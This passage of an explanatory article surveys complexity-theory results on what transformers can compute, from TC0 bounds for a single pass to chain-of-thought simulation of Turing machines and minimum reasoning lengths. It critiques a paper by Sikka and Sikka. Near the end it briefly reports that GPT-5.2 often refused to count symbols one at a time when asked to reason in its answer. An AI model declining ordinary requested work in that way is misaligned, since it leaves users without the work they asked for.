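The argument starts from the small amount of information at each position. With log precision, the vector at a position has at most c × log₂ N bits, for some constant c. If N is 1,024 and c is 2, the vector has at most 20 bits and so about a million possible values. A circuit can therefore compute any function of the vector with a look-up table. The table has one AND gate for each possible value, which detects that value, and one OR gate for each output bit, which combines the AND gates for the values where that bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates, the circuit has depth three, however complicated the function is.

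The table has N^c rows, which is polynomial in N but can be extremely large. Each vector in Llama-3.2-3B holds about 49,000 bits at 16-bit precision, so c would be nearly 5,000 at this length. Nobody could build such a circuit, but the proof only requires its size to be polynomial in N.

The circuit for one layer then works as follows:

1. Look-up tables compute the attention score for every pair of positions at once (depth 3).
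2. For each position, an adding circuit with majority gates adds up its N scores (depth a, which doesn't depend on N).
3. Look-up tables divide each score by that total and multiply the result by the matching value (depth 3).
4. Adding circuits sum the N weighted values for each position (depth a).
5. Look-up tables compute the feed-forward part (depth 3).

One layer therefore has depth 9 + 2a. Turning the tokens into vectors adds another 3, so a model with 80 layers becomes a circuit of depth 723 + 160a, whatever the prompt's length. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a program with logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for any N, which rules out circuits with uncomputable answers built in.

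A different activation function or way of scoring pairs wouldn't get a model out of TC0, since a look-up table can hold any function. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that every architecture as parallel as the transformer has a similar limit. That parallelism also makes transformers practical to train at a huge scale, hence the "tradeoff" in their title.

Look-up tables become too large if the numbers have many more bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of rows. Chiang replaced them with known constant-depth circuits for multiplication and division, and computed the exponentials in softmax by adding up enough terms of a series. The bound then holds even if the number of bits is polynomial in N.

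### Why five cups are enough

The swaps can be worked out in parallel. As with the column of numbers, combining neighbours in pairs reduces 1,024 swaps to a single rearrangement of the cups in ten rounds, so the task is in NC1.

For addition, majority gates bring the number of rounds down to a constant, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter and counting is enough. Changing the order of swaps, however, can change the result. If cups A, B and C stand in a row, swapping the first two positions and then the last two gives B, C, A, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B.

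In 1986 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that tracking five cups is complete for NC1, meaning that a simple procedure can convert any problem in NC1 into a list of moves of the cups. Tracking the cups is therefore at least as hard as any other problem in the class.

The conversion turns each true-or-false statement into a list of moves that sends the cups round a cycle of all five positions if the statement is true and leaves every cup where it was if it is false. The list for "X and Y" consists of the moves for X, the moves for Y, the moves for X in reverse, and the moves for Y in reverse. If either statement is false, its moves do nothing, and the other statement's moves cancel out. If both are true, the moves don't cancel, because their order matters.

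Suppose the moves for X take a cup from position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and the moves for Y take it from 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. A ball that starts in position 1 then travels like this:

| | Moves for X | Moves for Y | X reversed | Y reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Only X true | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Y true | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

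The ball ends in position 3 if both statements are true and in position 1 otherwise. When both are true, the combined moves again form a cycle of all five positions, so they can be used as part of a longer expression. "Not" takes one extra fixed rearrangement, and "or" can be built from "and" and "not".

Each level of a circuit makes the list about four times as long. A circuit with log₂ n levels therefore becomes a list of roughly n² rearrangements, each of which takes at most four swaps. The trick doesn't work with four cups or fewer. Their rearrangements break down into a few stages of counting, which TC0 circuits can do.

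So if a TC0 circuit could track five cups for every N, TC0 would contain all of NC1. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can do the task in one pass at every length. Chiang gives another example, using formulas built from 0, 1, "and", "or" and "not". A transformer can check in one pass that the brackets in such a formula match, but working out whether the formula is true is NC1-complete, like tracking the cups.

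### Finding a route, and what the results assume

Deciding whether a route joins two towns is a similar problem. With 1,000 towns and 1,500 two-way roads, a search outwards from the first town takes at most 3,000 steps, because it looks at each road at most twice. But the search has to reach one town before it can continue to the next. This problem is complete for L, so one pass can't solve it in general unless TC0 = L.

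One-way streets make the problem harder. It is then complete for NL, the class of problems that a computer with logarithmic memory could solve if it always guessed right, for example about which street to take at each junction. NL lies between L and P.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) gives a short argument that one pass can't go beyond L. A program can compute any number in the top layer with a handful of counters if it recomputes the numbers from lower layers whenever it needs them, instead of storing them. This is very slow but takes little memory. The resulting bound is weaker than TC0, but it is enough to show that one pass can't handle one-way streets if L and NL differ.

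| Task | One pass fails on some long inputs if |
|---|---|
| Following a ball under five cups | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Deciding whether two-way roads join two towns | TC0 ≠ L |
| Deciding whether one-way streets lead from one place to another | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Following if-then rules to a conclusion, or solving a system of linear equations | TC0 ≠ P |

The first assumption is the strongest, since each class contains the ones above it. A proof of any of the four would show that TC0 differs from P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open in August 2026. The lower bounds of November 2026, VP ≠ VNP and the exponent of matrix multiplication, concern circuits that add and multiply numbers, so they don't settle this question.

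They do make it hard to guess how long the question will stay open. Aaronson (2026) writes in the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

### Limits that need no assumption

Some limits on transformers don't depend on any unproved assumption. Michael Hahn proved an early one in 2020 for models with hard attention, in which each position takes only the value with the highest score. No such model of fixed depth solves PARITY, or checks whether brackets match, at every length. Roughly speaking, Hahn showed how to fix some of the input bits so that the output depends on only a few of the remaining bits. But changing any one of the remaining bits changes the parity, so the model must get some inputs wrong.

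Real models use softmax instead. Chen, Peng and Wu point out in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) that two layers with softmax can solve both of Hahn's problems. According to Peng and colleagues, Hahn's limits seem to apply only to unrealistically large inputs.

Peng and colleagues' main result covers softmax attention, but only for a single layer. In their setup, a prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the profession of each possible mother, then ends with a question about the profession of John's mother. The model must produce the answer at the position that holds "John" in the question.

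The position with the question receives one weighted sum per attention head from the part of the prompt about professions, along with the total weight. The weights can depend on John, but not on his mother Helen, because the layer hasn't yet identified her. The same sums and weights must therefore contain enough information to give the profession of any possible mother. With H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number, they hold H × (d + 1) × p bits. A full list of professions, with n possibilities for each of n mothers, contains n × log₂ n bits. If the list contains more bits than the position can receive, two different lists produce the same values there, and the layer gets at least one of them wrong for some mother.

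Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads with 128 numbers each, so at 16 bits per number the limit for one of its layers is 49,536 bits, enough for about 4,100 people. With 10,000 people and random lists, the theorem guarantees that one layer will answer at least 21 per cent of questions wrongly. These are realistic sizes, but the model has 28 layers, and a second layer can look up Helen once the first has found her. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not hold for multiple layers.

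Chen and colleagues extended the idea to any fixed number of layers, L. Their task is a chain of L look-ups, each of which needs the result of the one before. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, so the last one needed comes first. Each position can only use earlier ones, so the early part of the prompt can't use results that come later. The proof treats each layer as one round of messages between parts of the prompt. After each round, a large set of inputs still gives the later parts the same information. After L rounds, some inputs with different correct answers still give the same information to the position that produces the answer.

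With one more layer, a small model can solve the task. The theorem also holds when the feed-forward part can compute any function, so no design of that part can avoid the limit.

But the theorem applies only to prompts of at least (H × d × p)^(2^(4L)) tokens. With the dimensions of Llama-3.2-3B, this comes to about 10^75 tokens for a single layer, a number with about 1,200 digits for two layers, and far more for all 28. Chen and colleagues have shown, without any assumption about complexity classes, that having a fixed number of layers limits what a model can compute, but their theorem doesn't predict a failure on any prompt that anyone will ever write.

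Their proof relies on positions being unable to attend to later ones. If every position could attend to the whole prompt, proving a similar bound would require a breakthrough on circuits with majority gates. The best general lower bounds for such circuits are only slightly above linear. At depth five, for example, PARITY is known to need roughly N^1.01 connections between gates, whereas separating TC0 from NC1 requires ruling out circuits of every polynomial size. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that bounds of the same general form, with a better constant and for an NC1-complete problem, would be enough to separate the two classes.

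### How much a few more layers help

All of these results keep the number of layers fixed while the input grows. Combining the swaps in pairs takes log₂ N rounds, so a model whose depth grew at that rate might be able to track them. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied looped transformers, which run the same block of layers more times for longer inputs. They proved that about log₂ N repetitions are enough to track the cups and to find routes.

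If the layers can differ from each other, as in ordinary models, tracking N swaps takes four layers for each doubling of N, plus five. A model with 32 layers could then track 64 swaps, and one with 80 layers could track 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out a rounding step.) The figure of 262,144 is twice the context window of Llama-3.2-3B. So although the proof shows that one pass fails at some N, a deep model could still succeed on every list that fits into the prompt, provided that training finds the right weights.

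To find which towns are connected, the model repeatedly doubles the maximum length of the routes it checks. Once it has computed which pairs of towns have a route of at most four roads between them, it can find the pairs with a route of at most eight by trying every town as the midpoint. Each doubling takes two layers, on top of a fixed 18. So 32 layers are enough for 128 towns, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion, a number Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded.

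That seems too optimistic, since the method also needs a blank token for every combination of two towns and a midpoint, or about 2.1 million blank tokens for 128 towns. A context window of 131,072 tokens has room for only 50 towns, however many layers the model has. The method also needs some attention heads that can see the whole prompt, and ordinary text-generating models don't have such heads.

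Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether transformers learn such solutions in training. They trained small models on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence on which each model was at least 95 per cent accurate. For models that used vectors of 512 numbers, that length grew exponentially with depth. Their fitted line gives about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and about 310 for 24 layers.

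Widening the vectors helped much less than adding layers. In six-layer models, doubling the width let the model track only about seven more rearrangements. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors with more than 600 trillion entries to match the 24-layer model. These models were trained only on this task, so a general language model of the same depth may well do worse.

Following if-then rules to a conclusion is complete for P. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even logarithmic depth would not be enough for this task unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution, which few theorists believe. Written reasoning is another way around the limit of fixed depth, since a model can write down the ball's position after each swap.

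### Operations and rounds

Sikka and Sikka's limit concerns the total number of operations. The TC0 bound concerns how many of them can happen one after another, and the communication bounds concern how much information can reach a position in each layer.

A task can take fewer steps than another and still be harder for a model with a fixed number of layers. Sikka and Sikka count matrix multiplication among the tasks a model can't do, although computing each bit of the product is in TC0. Following a ball through 1,000 swaps takes a thousandth as many steps as multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices the schoolbook way, yet tracking swaps in general is probably outside TC0. A fixed number of layers therefore seems to rule out tasks that take far fewer steps than any in the Sikka paper.

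Counting operations can still matter for highly parallel tasks. Suppose a prompt lists whether each pair among 300 people are friends, and asks whether any ten of them are all friends with each other. A constant-depth circuit can check every group of ten at once, so the task is in TC0. But there are about 1.4 × 10^18 such groups, and one pass of Llama-3.2-3B over the 44,850 pairs performs at most about 10^15 operations. One pass therefore can't check every group separately, although a cleverer method might not need to check them all.

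## Running a program step by step: what written reasoning adds

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit described in their paper, partly because each reasoning token still comes from a single pass through the model. One step of the reasoning may need more computation than a pass provides. Whether this is a problem depends on how much computation each token requires.

In the five-cup example, a model can follow the ball through 1,000 swaps by writing the ball's position after each one. Each step requires little computation because the new position depends only on the last one written and the next swap in the list. The model can find that swap by counting the positions it has written so far.

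The approach works for many problems besides the one with cups. In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that an idealised transformer, with a different design from today's text generators, can imitate any computer program. In 2023 Guhao Feng and colleagues showed that a chain of thought lets transformers solve some problems that they probably can't solve in one pass, including one that is complete for P. Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how the range of problems a text-generating model can solve depends on the number of tokens it writes.

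### One token per step

Their proof uses Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head that sits on one cell at a time, and a state from a short list. At every step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed set of rules. The matching rule determines which symbol the machine writes in the cell, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next. Such a machine can run any ordinary program, though more slowly.

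A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records only the symbol written, the head's move and the new state. The model never writes out the whole tape or the head's position, so it has to compute from earlier tokens which symbol is under the head.

A machine that counts in binary shows how this works. Its tape starts with the marker #, followed by a number with its lowest digit first. In the state "back", the head moves left until it reaches #, then moves right and switches to "add". In the state "add", if the head reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves right to carry the 1. If it reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves left and switches to "back". Starting from the tape #00, with the head on # in the state "back", the machine counts from 0 to 3 in eight steps.

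| Step | Head on cell | Symbol read | Where the symbol comes from | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | # | Input | #, right, add |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Input | 1, left, back |
| 3 | 0 | # | Step 1 | #, right, add |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Step 2 | 0, right, add |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | Input | 1, left, back |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | Step 4 | 0, left, back |
| 7 | 0 | # | Step 3 | #, right, add |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | Step 6 | 1, left, back |

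Suppose the model is about to write the token for step 6 and needs the head's position. The five tokens so far moved the head right, left, right, right and left. If right counts as +1 and left as −1, the moves add up to 1, so the head is on cell 1. But attention computes averages, so the layer gets 1/6, which is the total divided by six tokens (the five moves and a start token that counts as 0).

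The model now has to find the latest token that wrote to cell 1. It also computed the head's position at every earlier step, but divided by a different number each time. Cell 1 came out as 1/2 at step 2 and as 1/4 at step 4, while cell 2 came out as 2/5 at step 5. None of these equals 1/6, so comparing the fractions directly finds no match.

Merrill and Sabharwal get around this with what they call a layer-norm hash. The model also computes 1 divided by the number of tokens and puts the two fractions side by side. The pair is (1/6, 1/6) at step 6, (1/4, 1/4) at step 4 and (2/5, 1/5) at step 5. Pairs for the same cell point in the same direction and differ only in length. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, rescales vectors to a fixed length, so it makes the pairs for cell 1 identical. (The hash also includes the negative of each number. The four numbers then average zero,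 and subtracting their average, which layer normalisation also does, changes nothing.) For cells q and k, the attention score becomes

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which is 1 if q and k are equal and less than 1 otherwise.

At step 6, the tokens from steps 2 and 4 score 1, the token from step 5 scores 0.95, and the tokens from steps 1 and 3 score 0.71. The model breaks the tie by subtracting a tiny penalty that is smaller for later tokens, so attention picks step 4, which wrote a 0 to cell 1. If no earlier token had written to the cell, the model would take the symbol from the input.

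The most recent token also contains the current state, "back". The feed-forward part looks up "back" and 0 in the machine's rules and produces the next token: write 0, move left, stay in "back".

All this takes a fixed number of layers, however long the machine has been running. When the machine stops, the model writes out the result, one token per symbol. Merrill and Sabharwal's version allows several tapes and keeps the input on a separate tape, but the idea is the same.

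Any computation can be divided into steps this small. The counting machine has two states and four symbols, including the blank, so producing each token requires finding the right symbol and looking up one of eight combinations. Sikka and Sikka are right that a step can be too big for one pass, but a model can split a big step into smaller ones.

### From a few tokens to all of P

Let CoT(t) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some log-precision transformer can solve if it writes t tokens before its answer, where t may depend on the input length n. TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and SPACE(s) the set it can solve with about s cells of memory. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

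TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n),

and that CoT(t) also lies within TIME(t² + n²), up to logarithmic factors.

The simulation proves that TIME(t) is contained in CoT(t). The memory bound holds because a program that imitates the transformer stores only the t tokens written so far and recomputes everything else for each new token in logarithmic memory. The time bound holds because the program goes through n + t positions and compares each with at most n + t earlier ones.

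With no reasoning tokens (t = 0), the time bound implies that no transformer can solve D, the problem built to defeat fast programs, in one pass. This is the repaired version of the Sikka theorem. With n³ tokens, a transformer can solve D, because D takes at most cubic time and the simulation needs one token per step. So the time hierarchy theorem, which Sikka and Sikka cite for their limit, also proves that written reasoning lets transformers solve more problems. The proof needs no unproved assumption about complexity classes.

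| Tokens before the answer | Enough for | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | Adding or multiplying numbers | TC0 |
| About log n | Nothing known beyond one pass | TC0 |
| About n | Following the ball under five cups | About n² steps |
| About n² | Finding a route through one-way streets | About n⁴ steps |
| Any polynomial number | Following if-then rules to a conclusion | P |

Letting a model write a logarithmic number of tokens adds little to what it can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such a model stays within L, and they couldn't find a concrete problem for which so few tokens would help. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why it stays within TC0. If a model writes log₂ n tokens and each is a 0 or a 1, only n different chains are possible. A circuit can try all of them at once and keep the answer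 from the one the model would write. With a larger vocabulary, the number of chains is a higher power of n, but still polynomial.

With about n tokens, a transformer can do everything a Turing machine does in n steps. It may still fail on some context-free languages, which are sets of strings with nested structure, such as expressions in brackets. The fastest known general method for recognising them takes about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices, or roughly n^2.25 steps after the proofs of autumn 2026. Unless a nearly quadratic method exists, n tokens aren't enough for all of these languages.

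If the number of tokens can be any polynomial, the bounds meet, because the square of a polynomial is also a polynomial. Transformers can then solve exactly the problems in P, which Merrill and Sabharwal believe was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

### Closer to deployed models

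The transformer in this proof differs from the ones people use. It replaces softmax with a form of hard attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions. A position can't attend to itself. Its layer normalisation can act on selected parts of a vector, whereas standard models normalise the whole vector.

Precision is a bigger problem, because the scores of neighbouring cells get closer together as the cell numbers rise. The gap between cells h and h − 1 is about 1/(2h⁴). Between cells 64 and 65 it is about 3 parts in 100 million, which is lost to rounding in a 32-bit score. The simulation therefore needs more digits of precision as the text gets longer.

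Li and colleagues instead kept the number of bits constant. In one pass, such a model can solve only problems in AC0, but if it writes T tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Each token is the output of one gate. The vector for each position encodes which gate comes next and where its two inputs are, attention fetches the inputs, and the feed-forward part applies the gate. The circuit can be any depth because each result goes back to the bottom layer as soon as the model writes it.

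This fits an earlier experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in which a model wrote only dots before its answer, one for each token the reasoning would have needed. It did no better than when it answered directly. In Li and colleagues' account, a chain of thought helps because its tokens carry results, which identical dots don't do.

The construction has a serious drawback, though. Because the position vectors contain the circuit, every problem needs its own set of them.

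*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that a transformer with softmax attention and one fixed set of weights can run any program. The proof uses a counter machine instead of a Turing machine. A counter machine has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. A counter's current value is its starting value plus all the changes so far, so attention can compute it by counting tokens, without having to find the latest write.

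For example, to decide whether a string contains an even number of a's, the machine counts them and subtracts 2 repeatedly until the count is 0 or negative. With four a's, the model writes "subtract 2" twice, reaches 0 and accepts. With five, it writes "subtract 2" three times and reaches −1, where no rule applies, so it rejects.

Counters don't record the order of the letters, so in Jiang and colleagues' construction the model first turns most inputs into numbers. It adds filler tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, ends in a pattern that encodes where a given letter occurs. For an input of 20 letters, this requires over two million tokens before the counter machine takes its first step.

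*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps the model's size and precision constant but needs extra tokens for every step. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses softmax attention and numbers with few bits, and lets the model grow slowly as the computation gets longer. The model finds the latest write by binary search, which takes about log₂(n) layers for a text of n tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

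| Proof | Attention | What the proof needs for longer computations | Tokens for t machine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Highest scores only | More precision, growing with log t | About t |
| Li and colleagues | Softmax | Longer vectors, and position vectors built for the problem | About t × log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Much more precision, growing with t | Exponential in t |
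| Li and Wang | Highest scores only | Position encodings fitted to the machine's memory | t × a small power of the memory |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | More layers and longer vectors, growing with log t | About t |

Brösamle and Eckstein seem to come closest to practice, since developers build larger models while using 16 bits or fewer. All five proofs still use hand-chosen weights and assume the model writes the correct token every time. A deployed model often picks tokens with some randomness, and one wrong token can spoil every later step.

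### What models learn

Merrill and Sabharwal note that their simulation doesn't show that training would find such weights. Li and colleagues tested this on small transformers with vectors of 512 numbers and varying depth. They trained each model for a million steps on batches of 64 fresh examples.

One task was to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, which is another form of the cups problem. The models solved it well with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy was mostly around 20 per cent, the same as guessing one of five positions.

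A chain of thought also gives a model more to learn from, because its training data contain the intermediate results. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. This training helped with adding numbers and taking the remainder, a task that one pass can do in parallel. On the rearrangements, the accuracy of those models also stayed near 20 per cent, so the improvement there came from reading the results back.

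Another task was to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime. Starting from 3 and dividing by 101, the results are 9, 81, 97 and 16. Cryptographers assume that when the divisor is a much larger number, the product of two primes, no parallel method is much faster than doing the squarings one after another. The small models had trouble with the simpler version with a small prime too, but one layer was enough with a chain of thought.

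Li and colleagues trained and tested their models on inputs of the same length. A model that has learned the method should also work on longer inputs. Jiang and colleagues trained models on five arithmetic tasks, including recognising primes and checking products, using inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 300. They wrote the numbers as tally marks or in binary, and gave some models an extra signal, taken from the proof, about how positions relate.

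| Accuracy on the five tasks, per cent | 1–100 tokens | 101–200 tokens | 201–300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally marks | 99.9–100 | 99.96–100 | 99.7–100 |
| Binary, with the position signal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Binary, without it | 64.4–95 | 0.02–0.4 | 0 |

Without the signal, a model's accuracy fell from 95 per cent on inputs of familiar lengths to below 0.5 per cent on inputs up to twice as long. The method existed in principle, and the model had seen plenty of correct examples, but what it learned didn't work on the longer inputs. Deployed models don't have this particular signal.

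Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) argue in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that such failures are to be expected. They use a theory of which methods a transformer will keep applying correctly at any length after it is trained on short examples by an idealised procedure. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding positions, the theory gives this guarantee only for problems in TC0, even with a chain of thought. The cup problem probably lies outside TC0, in which case the guarantee does not cover it.

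Tally marks are a special case because only their number matters, so a family of circuits can have the right answer for each number built in.

The obstacles are copying long strings and finding the latest occurrence of something. The simulation of a Turing machine relies on the second, because it looks up the latest write to a cell. Kraus and colleagues remove both obstacles by changing what the model writes. Each cell gets its own name, a token called a signpost, and the model records changes of value instead of values. In the counting example, cell 1 changes from 0 to 1 at step 2, back to 0 at step 4, and to 1 again at step 8. By counting two changes to 1 and one back to 0, the model can tell that the cell now contains 1.

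With these two changes, the guarantee covers every Turing machine, and the chain is only a constant factor longer than the computation. But the vocabulary has to grow with the problem, because every cell needs a name. Kraus and colleagues also found that signposts and recorded changes helped small models handle longer inputs, and that using them in prompts improved the answers of existing models such as Llama-3.3-70B.

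The TC0 result concerns guarantees for unlimited lengths under an idealised form of training. It doesn't imply that a model will fail at the lengths it was trained on, or show how far beyond them it will start to fail.

Brösamle and Eckstein used Sudoku to study both questions. They trained small transformers to write out a standard search, which tries a digit, follows the consequences and backtracks when it gets stuck. Models trained on shorter chains failed on puzzles that needed much longer ones. A six-layer model trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens did badly even on lengths it had seen. Increasing the model to eight layers fixed this, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

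They also trained a twelve-layer model that regularly wrote a summary of the search and then continued from the summary alone. It trained on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens each, then solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between one and nine million tokens. These chains were hundreds or thousands of times longer than any in training, but the model never had to read more text at once than it had in training.

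### What remains of the objection

Each token of a chain of thought takes about as much computation as a token of a direct answer. This limits how much a model can compute with a given number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's time bound implies that a problem that provably takes n³ steps needs at least about n^1.5 tokens of reasoning, ignoring logarithmic factors. Sikka and Sikka's formula gives nearly the same limit if N counts the tokens the model has written as well as those in the prompt. If the software stores its intermediate results, attention over a text of N tokens takes about N² × d operations per layer in total.

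The Sikka paper's point about a single step is a sound practical warning. A model that writes a five-digit product without any working is attempting too much in one pass, even if it writes thousands of other tokens before and after. The proofs show that the work can always be split into smaller steps, but a deployed model splits it in whatever way it learned in training.

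## Listing every string of a given length: how many tokens a task needs

A model that splits its work into small steps has to write tokens for each step, and some tasks take more tokens than a model can write. One such task is the first example in the Sikka paper, which is to list every string of length k that can be made from n symbols. There are n^k such strings, because each of the k places can hold any of the n symbols. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model can't do this once n^k far exceeds N² × d.

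Producing the next string is easy, though. As on a car's mileage counter, the last symbol that isn't yet the highest goes up by one, and every symbol after it resets to the lowest. With the letters a, b and c, "abcc" leads to "acaa". With 0 and 1, 0111 leads to 1000. To write each symbol, the model needs to know the symbol in the same place in the previous string and whether all the symbols after that one were already the highest. A single AND gate can check whether they were, so one pass is enough for each symbol, however long the list gets.

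The obstacle is the length of the answer.

| Length of the binary strings (k) | Number of strings | Symbols to write |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 106,496 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 229,376 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 32.2 billion |

At one token per digit, the list for k = 13 fits into Llama-3.2-3B's window of 131,072 tokens, but the list for k = 14 doesn't. The list for k = 20 is about 20 times as long as a window of a million tokens. Packing three digits into each token would raise the limit for Llama-3.2-3B only to k = 14.

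Sikka and Sikka's argument is stronger here than for matrix multiplication, because no method can write 21 million symbols in fewer than 21 million steps. Still, their threshold doesn't show where the limit is. With a 30-token prompt, N² × d is about 2.8 million for Llama-3.2-3B. The number of symbols doesn't exceed that until k = 18, when the output is already far too long for the context window.

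The Sikka paper also claims that a model can't carry out any variant of the task, such as counting the strings. This is a mistake, because the number of strings of length k over n symbols is n^k, which can be computed without listing them. For binary strings of length 20, four squarings (2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536) and one more multiplication (65,536 × 16) give 1,048,576. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters from the English alphabet, but that number has only 15 digits. A model may well get one of those digits wrong, but not because there are too many strings to list.

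### How much reasoning some tasks need

Sikka and Sikka's second reason for doubting reasoning models is that the models' token budgets are far smaller than many complex tasks require. They give no figures for the budgets or for the number of tokens the tasks need. The answer itself is usually short, so whether a budget is large enough depends mainly on how much reasoning must come before the answer.

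In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved minimum chain-of-thought lengths for four tasks. Their models use unique hard attention, in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position. The numbers of layers and heads stay fixed, but the vectors and the vocabulary may grow with the input.

| Task | Tokens needed, up to a constant factor | A chain that is about this short |
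|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | The parity so far, after each bit |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | A Fourier method that writes the whole product in about N × log N tokens |
| Median of N numbers | N | The lower half of the numbers, in order |
| Finding a route through E one-way streets between V places | E × log V | A search outwards from the start |

The last minimum is also in proportion to the length of the prompt, since it takes about log V digits to name a place.

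The proof extends Michael Hahn's argument about one pass, which shows that after some input bits are fixed, everything the network computes from the input depends on only a few of the others. Suppose that fixing another 50 bits then determines any one token of the chain. If the chain has ten tokens, fixing 500 more bits determines all of it, including the answer. But if the input still has a free bit, flipping it changes the parity but not the model's answer. A correct chain must therefore get longer as the input does. The 50 is an example, and the actual number depends on the model's layers and heads, so the theorem establishes how fast the chain has to grow but not how many tokens a particular model needs.

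The same argument covers every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as following a ball under five cups. Each of these tasks needs either no chain or one that grows in proportion to the input. Following the ball needs the long chain, so a model with this kind of attention can't do much better than writing down the ball's position after each swap. Filler tokens such as dots can't replace the chain efficiently, and for parity the model would need more than any polynomial number of them.

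These minimums depend on the type of attention. With softmax and hand-picked weights, a transformer can compute parity without a chain. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another type of attention allows much shorter chains that a model could also learn. They trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, leaving out part of the chain. The models succeeded when the chain contained every second or third running parity, but not when it contained many fewer.

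Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, start from a different bottleneck. In their model of a transformer, wherever the text is cut, the next token can depend on what came before the cut only through a summary of a few bits and a few tokens that attention picks out. They proved that, under this limit, three tasks need a chain of thought whose length grows at least in proportion to the input's length. The tasks are deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s; deciding whether a list contains two numbers that, added to the last one, give a multiple of some number m; and finding a route through one-way streets.

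The proof for the first task is a counting argument. If the summary has three bits, there are eight possible summaries, so among nine beginnings with different numbers of 1s, at least two must have the same summary. Some ending gives one of them a majority of 1s but not the other, yet the model has the same information in both cases. Attention can't tell the beginnings apart either, because it is drawn to identical tokens placed in all nine. Tomlinson and colleagues extend this to chains of thought by showing that two such inputs can stay indistinguishable after every written token, unless the chain is long enough.

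The two papers have different results for parity. Computing it takes a long chain with unique hard attention, but no chain in the model of Tomlinson and colleagues, because a one-bit summary can carry the parity of everything before the cut. So neither result applies to all transformers. In both papers, finding a route takes a chain whose length is proportional to the number of streets.

Some tasks need a chain but only a short one. Suppose each entry in a list of 10,000 gives the position of another entry, and the model has to follow 13 of these pointers. It can do this by writing 13 tokens. A single pass can't do this in general if the number of pointers to follow grows with the list, at least in Tomlinson and colleagues' theoretical model.

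They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the three harder tasks, with inputs of up to 101 items and 500 problems for each size. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning on, even at the lowest setting, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for 101 items on the first two tasks, about 80 to 90 per item.

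Much of this was unnecessary. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in its answer in exactly 200 words, it was still nearly perfect on number-matching and route-finding problems with 101 items. Limits of 50 and 100 words were too tight. Written reasoning also failed on the majority task, but there it was because the model often refused to count the symbols one at a time or jumped straight to a wrong total.

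### Why larger minimums are hard to prove

All of these minimums are modest, growing roughly in proportion to the length of the input. Many people would guess that a difficult scheduling problem needs far more reasoning than that, but proving it would mean solving some of the hardest problems in complexity theory.

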